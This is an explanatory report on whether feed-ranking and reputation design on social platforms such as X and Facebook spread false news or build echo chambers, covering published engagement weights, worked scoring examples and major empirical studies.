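# Echo chambers and fake news on social platforms: can ranking and reputation design counteract them?

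## What are echo chambers and fake news, and how does a feed choose its posts?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X (called Twitter until 2023) show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts that software picks and orders for that person. Critics have long said that this software helps false claims spread and surrounds people with others who already agree with them. Researchers and platforms have proposed design changes in response. Some add a prompt or a delay before a user can share. Others bring in posts from the other political side, order the feed by something other than predicted reactions, give more reach to people and news sites with a good record, or let users write and rate corrections.

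Whether such a design change works depends on its goal, because it can change what people see without changing what they share, or change both without changing what they believe or how they feel about their opponents.

### False claims and fake news

A false claim is a statement that fact-checkers or clear evidence show to be untrue. Misinformation usually means false claims in circulation, whatever the motive for sharing them, though some writers reserve the word for honest mistakes. Disinformation is a false claim spread by someone who knows it is false and wants to deceive. If a propagandist invents a story about a rigged ballot count, the post is disinformation, but the same post is not disinformation when a retired teacher believes it and reshares it to warn friends. A ranking system has only the post and people's reactions to it to work from, so research on feeds mostly sets motive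 aside and studies false claims as such.

Fake news is a false claim presented as news, such as an invented story on a website designed to look like a local paper. Many researchers now avoid the term because politicians have also used it to dismiss accurate reporting they disliked.

Checking posts one at a time is slow, so many studies instead count links to low-credibility sources, which are news sites that experts or panels of ordinary readers rate as unreliable. This measure is imperfect because unreliable sites also publish plenty of true sentences, and good newspapers sometimes get a story wrong. If an experiment cuts the number of links to low-credibility sites, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that people also saw fewer false claims.

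### Bubbles and chambers

The activist and writer Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. Pariser, who is on the political left, had noticed links from conservative friends disappearing from his Facebook feed. He had been clicking more often on his liberal friends' posts, and Facebook's software had adjusted the feed to match. He worried that Facebook's users had not chosen this filter and could not see what it removed, whereas people who buy a partisan newspaper know its slant.

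The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks public debate has confused epistemic bubbles with echo chambers. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble as a social structure that leaves out relevant voices, perhaps by accident. People can end up in one through Pariser's filter bubble, or because their friends all vote the same way. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust everyone outside it. They may know what outsiders say, but they dismiss those outsiders as corrupt, paid or foolish, and so come to depend on a small set of approved sources. Nguyen thinks this resembles cult indoctrination.

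A remedy that works for a bubble may not work for an echo chamber. People in a bubble lack information, so supplying it may be enough, but people in an echo chamber already have a reason to discount outside sources and may take a hostile post from the other side as further proof that the insiders were right. Nguyen therefore expects exposure alone to burst bubbles but perhaps to strengthen echo chambers. A community can be both a bubble and an echo chamber if it leaves out some outside voices and discredits the rest.

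In this report, an echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly see views they already hold and also distrust outside ones. Distrust is hard to measure because a platform's logs record which posts appeared on a screen but not trust, so much of the research on "echo chambers" is about exposure. Cross-cutting exposure means seeing posts from people or outlets on the other political side.

A feed can be one-sided because of whom the user follows, as well as because of software. Homophily is the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, in friendship and marriage as much as online. Suppose a user follows forty accounts, and thirty-six of them lean the same way. A chronological feed lists posts from followed accounts with the newest first and makes no predictions. If every account posts equally often, about nine-tenths of the posts in that feed will lean the same way. Fair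 criticism of a ranking system therefore has to focus on what the system adds to this baseline.

### How a ranked feed works

Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or keep watching them. According to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

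The platform holds too many posts to score them all for every user, so it first collects a pool of candidates. Twitter called this step "candidate sourcing", Fortune (2023) reported when the company published part of its code. According to X, the pool now combines recent posts from accounts the user follows with posts from other accounts that a machine-learning model selects as promising for that user. The pool contains a few thousand posts.

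Next, a model trained on people's past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in each possible way, such as liking, replying to, reposting or reporting it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walk-through of the code X released in August 2026, counts about sixty such predictions per post.

The platform then multiplies each probability by a weight, a number the company has chosen to reflect how much it values that reaction, and adds up the products:

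**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)**

Unwelcome reactions carry negative weights, so a high chance of a report lowers the score. The software then sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. X makes several adjustments between adding up the scores and showing the posts. The same walk-through describes a discount for repeated authors, which leaves an author's second post with 62.5% of its score and the third with 43.75%. Another discount multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. X selects fifty posts but shows thirty-five, because later safety checks will remove a few.

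The sum has no term for whether a post is true. Accuracy can affect the order only through people's reactions, or through a separate filter or adjustment that the company adds.

### The weights Twitter and X have published

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, thought the most important part was the list of weights in the engagement formula. Twitter published the weights separately because staff change them too often to keep them in the code. According to Narayanan, no major platform had published its engagement formula before.

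In Twitter's code, a like counted 0.5 and a retweet 1. Replies counted for far more, though outside readers disagree on how much. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that one reply was worth 27 retweets. The *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party reading of the code, gives a reply a weight of 13.5, which equals 27 likes. Either someone confused likes with retweets or Twitter changed the weight; Narayanan noted that the company had already revised the file once within days. The largest positive weight, which is undisputed, was 75 for a reply that the post's own author then answered. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback such as "not interested" and −369 for a report.

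X has since rebuilt the system. In January 2026 it published a version that runs on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model of Musk's AI company, according to PPC Land. The earlier ranking used hundreds of rules and signals written by engineers, and the newsletter helloai quotes X as saying that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. The new system still makes predictions, weights them and adds them up. For some months X did not publish the weights, even in a May update that let outsiders run the pipeline themselves. It released them on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). The August figures below come from Social Media Today. A dash means that these accounts give no figure.

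| Predicted reaction | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 (or 27) | 5 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | – |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43 |
| Mute | – | −59 |
| Block | – | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

So replies now carry less weight than they did, and private shares carry more. Friends are an exception. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that when two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

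The weights multiply the predicted probabilities of one viewer's reactions, not counts of past reactions, so the claim people shared after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 / 0.5), is wrong. Reports are also much rarer than likes, and a rare reaction needs a large weight to affect the total. A reaction's contribution to the score is its weight times its predicted probability. In the *Engagement Weight Calculator*'s sample post, the viewer has a 20% chance of liking and a 5% chance of replying. The like contributes 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the score, and the reply, though a quarter as likely, contributes 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.675.

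In 2023, Narayanan was glad that Twitter's formula did not seem to include how long a user would pause on a post, because people slow down for trash they would never endorse. X's August 2026 code does include it, at 0.004 per second. That weight is tiny, since 125 seconds count as much as a like that is certain to happen, but in October Musk described new models meant to predict more accurately how long a user will view a post and whether they will read to the end. X had not said how much these predictions would count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

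Publishing all this reveals less than one might hope. In 2023 Twitter withheld the trained models and the data on privacy grounds, and Narayanan thinks data matters much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same records of behaviour will act more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets. X went further in its August 2026 release. Its head of product, Keith Coleman, said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. But a transformer is harder to inspect than a list of rules. The social scientist Gregor Wiedemann points out in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions openly contained a preference for Musk's own posts, and he calls the transformer version less transparent than it first appears.

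### A worked example

Suppose one user's pool holds two posts about a new vaccine, one calm and accurate, the other angry and false. All the probabilities here are invented, but the weights for likes (0.5) and reposts (1) are the published ones.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, accurate post | 20% | 4% | 1% | 0.275 | **0.15** |
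| Angry, false post | 8% | 3% | 6% | **0.88** | 0.13 |

With the 2023 reply weight, the calm post scores 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.135 = 0.275 and the angry post scores 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.81 = 0.88. The angry post ranks first even though the user is less likely to like or repost it. The two posts tie at a reply weight of 1.4. The calm post would rank first at a weight of 1, but the angry post would still rank first at X's current weight of 5 (0.37 against 0.19).

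That calculation leaves out reports. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user reports the angry post, X's weight of −234 lowers the post's score by 0.234 to about 0.14, below the calm post. So the penalty may be enough to move the post down for a user who hates it. But a user who agrees with the post won't report it, so it stays on top for that user. As a result, the negative weights give the least protection to the people most inclined to believe a false claim.

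The angry post also gains from replies that say it is wrong, because a rebuttal counts as a reply just as a thank-you does. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes research suggesting that X's ranking does treat outrage as a sign of interest. The angry-post example shows only that the arithmetic *can* favour a false post. Whether ranking gives false posts more reach in practice than a chronological feed would (the extra reach is called amplification) depends on how people react. Designers can also change which reactions count. Bridging-based ranking, for example, rewards posts that please people who usually disagree.

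### Reading the evidence

Much of the evidence on feeds is observational. Researchers record what people see and what they think, and look for patterns. For example, they might find that heavy users of a ranked feed are more hostile to the other party than people who switch to the chronological one. The ranking may have made them hostile, hostile people may enjoy the ranked feed more, or something else, such as an interest in politics, may increase both hostility and use of the ranked feed. Statistical adjustment helps account for the differences researchers measured but does little about the others.

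A randomized experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to feeds at random. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the feed. It is hard to tell from such an experiment what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once, because the participants still share the platform with people whose feeds have stayed the same.

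Experimenters often report results in standard deviations. The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average, and dividing by it puts outcomes with different units on one scale:

**effect = (average in the treated group − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation**

Affective polarization, the gap between the warmth people feel toward their own party and toward the other, is often measured on a 100-point scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard deviation is 25 points and a new feed narrows the gap by 2.5 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person with the new feed would be at the 46th percentile of the control group, a difference too small to notice in conversation. The psychologist Jacob Cohen's rough rule of thumb treats 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large,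 but a shift of 0.1 across a hundred million users may still be worth having if the new feed has few downsides and the effect lasts.

An estimate near zero should be reported with its margin of error. An estimated effect of 0.01 with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.04 is good evidence against a large effect. With an interval from −0.3 to 0.32, the same estimate is almost uninformative, since the true effect could be sizeable in either direction. A change can also look large or small depending on how it is expressed. If low-credibility sources fall from 4% of a feed to 3%, the drop can be accurately reported as a 25% cut or as a change in one post out of every hundred.

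## Does ranking by engagement spread false claims further?

The feed in the invented vaccine example favoured false posts. To find out whether real feeds do too, researchers have had to measure how often people come across false news, then separate the effect of people's own taste for it from any effect of the software.

### How much false news people see

Americans estimate that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation, according to *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a research review by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024). The measured shares are far lower. Around the 2016 US election, sites that researchers classed as untrustworthy drew 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites. From 2017 to 2021, such sites drew between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Counting television, fake news sites make up about 0.1%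 of Americans' media diet.

Large raw counts can obscure how small a share of people's feeds these posts make up. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, and the press repeated that number widely. Those posts made up 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds, or one post in 25,000.

Averages can also mislead, because a small minority sees most of the dubious material. Nir Grinberg and colleagues studied this in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* (2019). According to Budak and colleagues' summary of the results, untrustworthy sources supplied 6.7% of political links, and 1% of users accounted for 80% of the exposures. If 1,000 users saw 1,000 dubious links between them in that proportion, ten people would see 800 of the links, or 80 each. The other 990 would see the remaining 200, about one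 link for every five people.

The measured share of fake news also depends heavily on what researchers count. In *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, Bovet and Makse (2019) found that 25% of 30 million tweets linking to news outlets in the five months before the election spread fake or extremely biased news. Their category is wider than Grinberg's, and they counted tweets, not views. Researchers who can see only what people share will probably also overestimate how much false news people read. In one American study that Budak and colleagues cite, 7.0% of clicks on links that had been publicly shared at least 100 times went to fake news sites, against 2.5% of clicks in representative data.

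Most of these figures describe Twitter before Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and changed its moderation. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) collected almost 11 million posts with links to news sites, nearly all from January 2024, on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Overall, posts linking to high-quality news still heavily outnumbered posts linking to low-quality news, but the mix varied a lot by platform. The news people shared was less reliable on platforms where they shared more conservative news. Mosleh and colleagues doubt that biased fact-checkers explain this, because panels with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives rate the sites much as fact-checkers do. They measured what people posted, so their data do not update the older figures on what people saw.

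### A few accounts do most of the sharing

Fake news sharing is even more concentrated than exposure to it. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, followed 664,391 registered US voters on Twitter from August to November 2020. On an average day, 7.0% of the political news links these voters shared led to fake news sources. A group of 2,107 people, 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of the fake news links.

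Earlier researchers had suspected that such "supersharers" used software to post for them. But Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that at most 7.1% of the supersharers looked like bots, and that their posting times were no different from other people's. Retweets made up about three-quarters of their tweets, against a third for the panel as a whole. The simplest explanation is that they retweeted by hand. The supersharers were 58 years old on average, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans.

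About one in twenty registered voters on Twitter followed at least one supersharer. On average, nearly a quarter of the fake news these followers could see from accounts they followed came from supersharers, and for 11.3% of them, supersharers were the only source of it.

Supersharers can reach people without a ranking algorithm. A chronological feed gives accounts space in proportion to how often they post, which favors someone who retweets all day, whereas X's current ranker lowers the scores of an author's second and third posts. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues calculated which posts were available to each person from the accounts they followed, not which posts Twitter displayed, so their figures cannot show whether ranking raised or lowered the supersharers' reach.

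### Do people pass on false stories more readily?

The best-known evidence that false claims spread further than true ones comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). According to MIT News, Twitter gave the team full access to its historical archive. The researchers took stories that six fact-checking organisations had ruled true, false or mixed, and searched Twitter for replies that linked to those organisations' sites. They then traced each reply to the tweet it answered and collected that tweet's retweets. This produced about 126,000 cascades (chains of reshares that each start from one post), involving some 3 million people, from 2006 to 2017.

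Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories travelled further and faster than true ones. A true story rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. The people who spread false stories had fewer followers and tweeted less than those who spread true ones, so well-connected accounts don't explain the difference. After adjusting for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status, the researchers estimated that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one. Bots sped up true and false stories equally, so human choice was the likely cause of the difference.

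Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that false rumours attracted people partly because they were novel. They compared the topics of each rumour with those of the tweets that a sample of its spreaders had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumours were less similar to those tweets than true ones were. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers did not claim that novelty causes retweets.

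A 70% difference at each step grows quickly along a chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each share of a true story leads on average to 0.5 further shares. The expected size of the whole cascade is then

**1 + 0.5 + 0.5² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2**

If each share of a true story leads to 0.5 further shares on average, a false story that spreads 70% more readily leads to 0.85. The false story's expected size is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7. Ten steps from the original post, it averages about 200 times as many shares as the true one (0.85¹⁰ against 0.5¹⁰).

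Vosoughi and colleagues reported that false cascades were larger, deeper and broader than true ones. However, large cascades tend to be deep and broad whatever they carry. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size and found that size accounted for nearly all the difference in shape. They concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and that false news is mainly more infectious. The central finding that false cascades were larger still holds, but explaining it doesn't require a special theory of how false news spreads.

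Cascade shapes are somewhat uncertain because Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who passed a story to whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) reports that this reconstruction rests on many assumptions and that the scope for error increases with the size of the cascade.

There are two bigger problems with using the 2018 result as evidence against ranked feeds. First, fact-checkers choose claims that seem important or doubtful, so, as Mosleh and colleagues point out, the true stories in the data poorly represent ordinary accurate news. A story also entered the data only if somebody replied to it with a fact-checking link. Second, Twitter did not introduce its ranked timeline until 2016, so for most of the study period people were retweeting false stories from a chronological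 feed.

### The same person's good and bad links

Mosleh and colleagues avoided the fact-checkers' selection by including every link to a news site that appears on a list of 11,520 rated domains. The ratings combine six sets of judgements by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. The researchers then asked whether a person gets more likes and reshares when posting a link to a poor source than when the same person posts a link to a good one. In simplified form, their model for each platform was

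**log(likes + reshares + 1) = b × source quality + the user's own baseline**

The baseline accounts for everything constant about a user, such as a large following or a gift for catchy phrases. If b is negative, a user's worse links outperform their better ones.

Mosleh and colleagues found that links to lower-quality sites drew more engagement on all seven platforms. Links to the lowest-quality sites drew roughly 7% more engagement than the same user's links to the highest-quality sites. The pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order, and a similar pattern appeared on the messaging app Telegram. If the pattern is just as visible without engagement-based ranking, biased ranking cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers think people may simply prefer novel, negative or moralising material.

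Seven percent is a modest advantage, much smaller than the 70% in the Vosoughi study. The two numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Any difference between true and false claims will shrink when researchers can grade only whole sites. The finding also looks less like a preference for false claims because the gap came more from weak engagement with well-known, high-quality outlets, such as the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, than from unusual success among the worst sites. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for paywalls.

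High-quality news still received far more likes and reshares in total because people posted much more of it. The study does not cover Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or Instagram because the researchers could not collect individual users' posts there.

### What Twitter's ranking added in 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. The extension covered the page while it worked so that participants wouldn't see the tweets early. The researchers built the chronological feed from the ten newest tweets by accounts the person followed.

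Each participant then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. They judged which emotions each tweet's author expressed and which emotions they felt when reading it. If a tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was, whether its author expressed hostility towards the other side, and whether reading it made them feel better or worse about each side. For every tweet, they also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

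The table gives the effect of the ranked feed relative to the chronological one, in standard deviations. A dash means the question applied only to political tweets.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | – | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | – | +0.24 |
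| Reader's feeling about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | – | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The effect on anger is large by the standards of this field. In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% showed hostility towards the other side, compared with 38%. Some of this difference could come from readers who see malice in anything an opponent writes, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets. Its labels gave broadly the same results.

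The ranked feed made participants like the other side less, but not by isolating them from it. Tweets from the other side rose from 11% of political tweets in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked one, while tweets from the user's own side rose from 48% to 50%.

The last row of the table bears on the usual defence of engagement ranking, that it gives people what they want. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet users surveyed by Milli and colleagues rated its tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, and its political tweets lower. So users were reacting to political posts that, on reflection, they did not want to see.

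Ranking by what people say they want, instead of by engagement, could make a feed calmer but strengthen an echo chamber. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the participant wanted to see them (1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent", −1 for "no") and keeping the ten with the highest scores. These feeds were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing the other side's tweets and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

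That result may be partly an artefact of the small pool. With only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, there may have been few courteous posts from opponents to choose from. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile posts without increasing the share from the reader's own side.

The study is also limited by its sample, which was younger and leaned more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. Participants rated ten tweets from each feed at one point in time, and a feeling recorded seconds after reading a tweet may not last. The long-run effect of ranking on content might be larger than the study measured, though. If writers learn that angry posts spread further, they will write more of them, and those posts will also appear in the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds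 would understate the effect.

Milli and colleagues measured hostility, but they did not ask survey respondents whether a tweet was true. An accurate but furious post about a senator's expenses scandal would count as angry and hostile, while a cheerful post about a fake cancer cure would not.

### The August 2026 "ragebait" study

In August 2026 several outlets reported that X feeds people posts that enrage them. One example was Lawrence Bonk's *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (2026), for Engadget. The reports were based on *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), in which Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues measured something more abstract than the headlines suggest.

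Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Each participant filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic human values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on people's judgements then rated how strongly each post expressed each value. This let the researchers order the 19 values for each user in two ways, by how much the user cared about them and by how much X's ranking favoured posts that expressed them. The rank correlation between two such orderings is 1 if they match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

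The accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the ones X was more likely to promote expressed values slightly opposed to the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication found a similar mismatch for Democrats and a very small positive match for Republicans.

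Epstein and colleagues looked to replies for an explanation. Users liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, and those Democrats replied to ran, on average, slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's published formula weighted them heavily. The researchers suggest a loop in which a user argues with an objectionable post, the system treats the reply as interest, and it then shows the user more such posts.

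The proposed feedback loop is plausible and fits both the published weights and Milli's results, but the evidence for it is limited. The engagement data for labelled posts covered 961 events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, the reply analysis rests on about 65 events. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Ziv Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the study was observational and that he did not want to speculate too much about the partisan gap. The gap might arise because X carries more right-wing posts, or because Democrats are more inclined to reply to posts they dislike.

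The study also did not score posts for anger or provocation, so its results don't show that the ranking promoted ragebait. The ranking gave its biggest boost to posts expressing conformity to rules, tradition and the security of society, and it played down posts about caring and concern for others. A post about tradition will anger some liberal users, but others will scroll past it. The analysis left out posts from accounts the user did not follow, which X mixes into the same feed.

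The data are also two years old. X has since rebuilt its ranker and lowered the weight on replies. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, said the company had cut recommendations of such posts by an order of magnitude, according to IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese report based on Engadget's. X had not formally responded to the study at that point, and Bier's statement can't replace a new audit.

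The team has built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the user's stated values. Epstein warned in Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that the extension could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes. Milli and colleagues had already encountered the same problem from the other direction.

### Hostile posts and false posts

The evidence that engagement ranking amplifies hostile political posts is fairly strong. Milli and colleagues compared ranked and chronological Twitter feeds for the same people and found about eight more hostile tweets per hundred political ones in the ranked feeds, a moderate increase. They cite a separate audit by Paul Bouchaud and colleagues, which also found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional tweets. It is less certain how well these findings apply to other platforms or to X's rebuilt ranker. The 2024 data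 from Epstein and colleagues point the same way, but only indirectly.

The case is much weaker for false claims. People seem somewhat more willing to like and reshare false or unreliable news, so a system that rewards likes and reshares could amplify it, but the little direct evidence on how X treats low-quality sources is mixed. X was the only platform in Mosleh and colleagues' study that reported how many people viewed each post. A user's low-quality links got more views there than the same user's high-quality ones, but the relationship between low quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the one between low quality and engagement. X's ranking may have held such links back, perhaps because many users ignore them, or the people who reshare unreliable news may have few followers.

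In a field experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned active American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to Fabio Giglietto's notes on the paper, the ranked feed carried 58.1% fewer posts from traditional news outlets and 27.4% more activist content. That fits Mosleh's finding that reputable newspapers draw little engagement for their quality. If ranking makes feeds less accurate, it may do so mostly by crowding out reliable news. But activists' posts can be accurate, so these figures don't show whether people saw more false claims.

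On Facebook and Instagram, the evidence suggests that ranking reduces the spread of false claims. People whom researchers moved to a chronological feed in 2020 saw more material from untrustworthy sources. A company can train its ranker on engagement and also use a separate rule to demote unreliable sites, and a chronological feed removes both.

Average effects may also hide what happens to the few users who see most of the dubious links. If 1% of users see 80% of these links, a sample of 806 people will include about eight such users, too few to tell whether ranking sends them more of what they already look for. Budak and colleagues read the research as showing that algorithms, on average, nudge people towards moderate content and offer extreme material mainly to those who have sought it out. They still want platforms held accountable for what this small group is shown, because its members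 see the most false and extreme content and the risk of real-world harm is greatest there.

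## Do algorithms or users create like-minded groups?

If feeds offer extreme material mainly to people who have already looked for it, users and software are both partly responsible for what those people see. Both are also partly responsible for one-sided feeds in general, which at least four processes can produce. People follow friends and accounts that resemble them. They click on posts they expect to agree with. The ranking promotes some posts over others, partly based on those clicks. The platform also suggests new friends, pages and groups, so it influences which accounts people follow.

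### From friends' posts to clicks

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) is the best-known attempt to separate these influences. Facebook employed and funded all three researchers, who had data that outsiders could not get. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their political views in their profiles, and the links to political and other serious news that circulated among them from July 2014 to January 2015.

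The researchers scored each story by averaging the stated ideology of the people who shared it, so a story shared mostly by conservatives counted as conservative regardless of its content. Users could have seen links posted by their friends 3.8 billion times. The links appeared on their screens 903 million times, and users clicked on them 59 million times. Since only about a quarter of the potential views reached the screen, the ranking had plenty of room to favour one side.

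Bakshy and colleagues measured how much of the news was cross-cutting at each stage. They found that the ranking made a cross-cutting story 8% less likely than a congenial one to reach a liberal's screen, and 5% less likely to reach a conservative's. Once a story was on the screen, liberals were 6% less likely to click on it if it was cross-cutting, and conservatives were 17% less likely. The first two rows of this table are their figures. The last two are rough estimates, made by applying those percentages to the second row and treating all other stories as congenial.

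| Share of news that was cross-cutting | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If users saw stories from random people | 45% | 40% |
| Stories friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| Stories the feed showed | about 22.5% | about 34% |
| Stories users clicked on | about 21% | about 30% |

Friends accounted for most of the loss among liberals, 21 of about 24 percentage points. Conservatives lost only 5 points at that stage, although the two groups had similar shares of friends from the other side. Conservatives made up 20% of the typical liberal's friends with a stated ideology, and liberals made up 18% of the typical conservative's. The difference arose because liberals had fewer friends who posted news from the other side. The ranking removed only one or two points for either group.

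Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. If "choices" means clicks, their figures support this for conservatives (17% for clicks, 5% for the algorithm) but not for liberals (6% and 8%). The conclusion holds for both groups only if choosing friends also counts as an individual choice, and Facebook influences that choice through its friend suggestions. Messing, one of the three researchers, later accepted this criticism. He wrote in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the 2015 conclusion had ignored friend recommendations and dismissed how much a site's interface steers its users.

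The study also left out news from Facebook pages and groups, which turned out to matter a great deal. Its sample is unusual too, since people who announce their politics in a profile may have more partisan habits than those who don't. The effects of ranking and clicking are also hard to separate. Facebook's ranking already took into account which sites a user had clicked on before, so some of the 8% and 5% attributed to ranking reflects the user's own past behaviour. Ranking also affects clicks, because it decides how high on the page a story appears, and people click less on stories further down. Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for position when they estimated users' preferences, which was right for that purpose. But if the ranking placed cross-cutting stories lower, the resulting loss of clicks would not show up in either percentage.

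### Facebook's news audiences in 2020

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the analysis on a much larger scale. They used aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election, and they also included pages and groups. Facebook's software predicted each user's ideology, so the study was not limited to people who stated theirs. Like the 2015 team, they compared the news users could have seen, the news they saw and the news they reacted to.

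Their measure of segregation comes from the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. In simplified form,

**segregation = average conservative share of the audience for what conservatives see − the same average for what liberals see**

The result is 0 if both sides see the same things and 1 if they see entirely different things.

González-Bailón and colleagues found high ideological segregation. It was higher in what people saw than in what they could have seen, and higher still in what they engaged with. A substantial part of the news system had an almost exclusively conservative audience, with no comparable part on the left. In *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* (Northeastern Global News), Lazer said that pages and groups were much more segregated than friends' posts. People keep friends they disagree with but have no similar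 reason to follow pages they dislike.

Of the political news links that Facebook's outside fact-checkers judged false, 97% had a mainly conservative audience. This figure counts links, not views, so it does not show how much of an average conservative's feed was false. It also depends on which claims the fact-checkers chose to examine, and the data covered only links shared more than 100 times and excluded images, videos and plain text posts. Still, such a wide gap is hard to attribute to these selection effects alone, and it fits the finding that about two-thirds of Twitter's supersharers in 2020 were registered Republicans.

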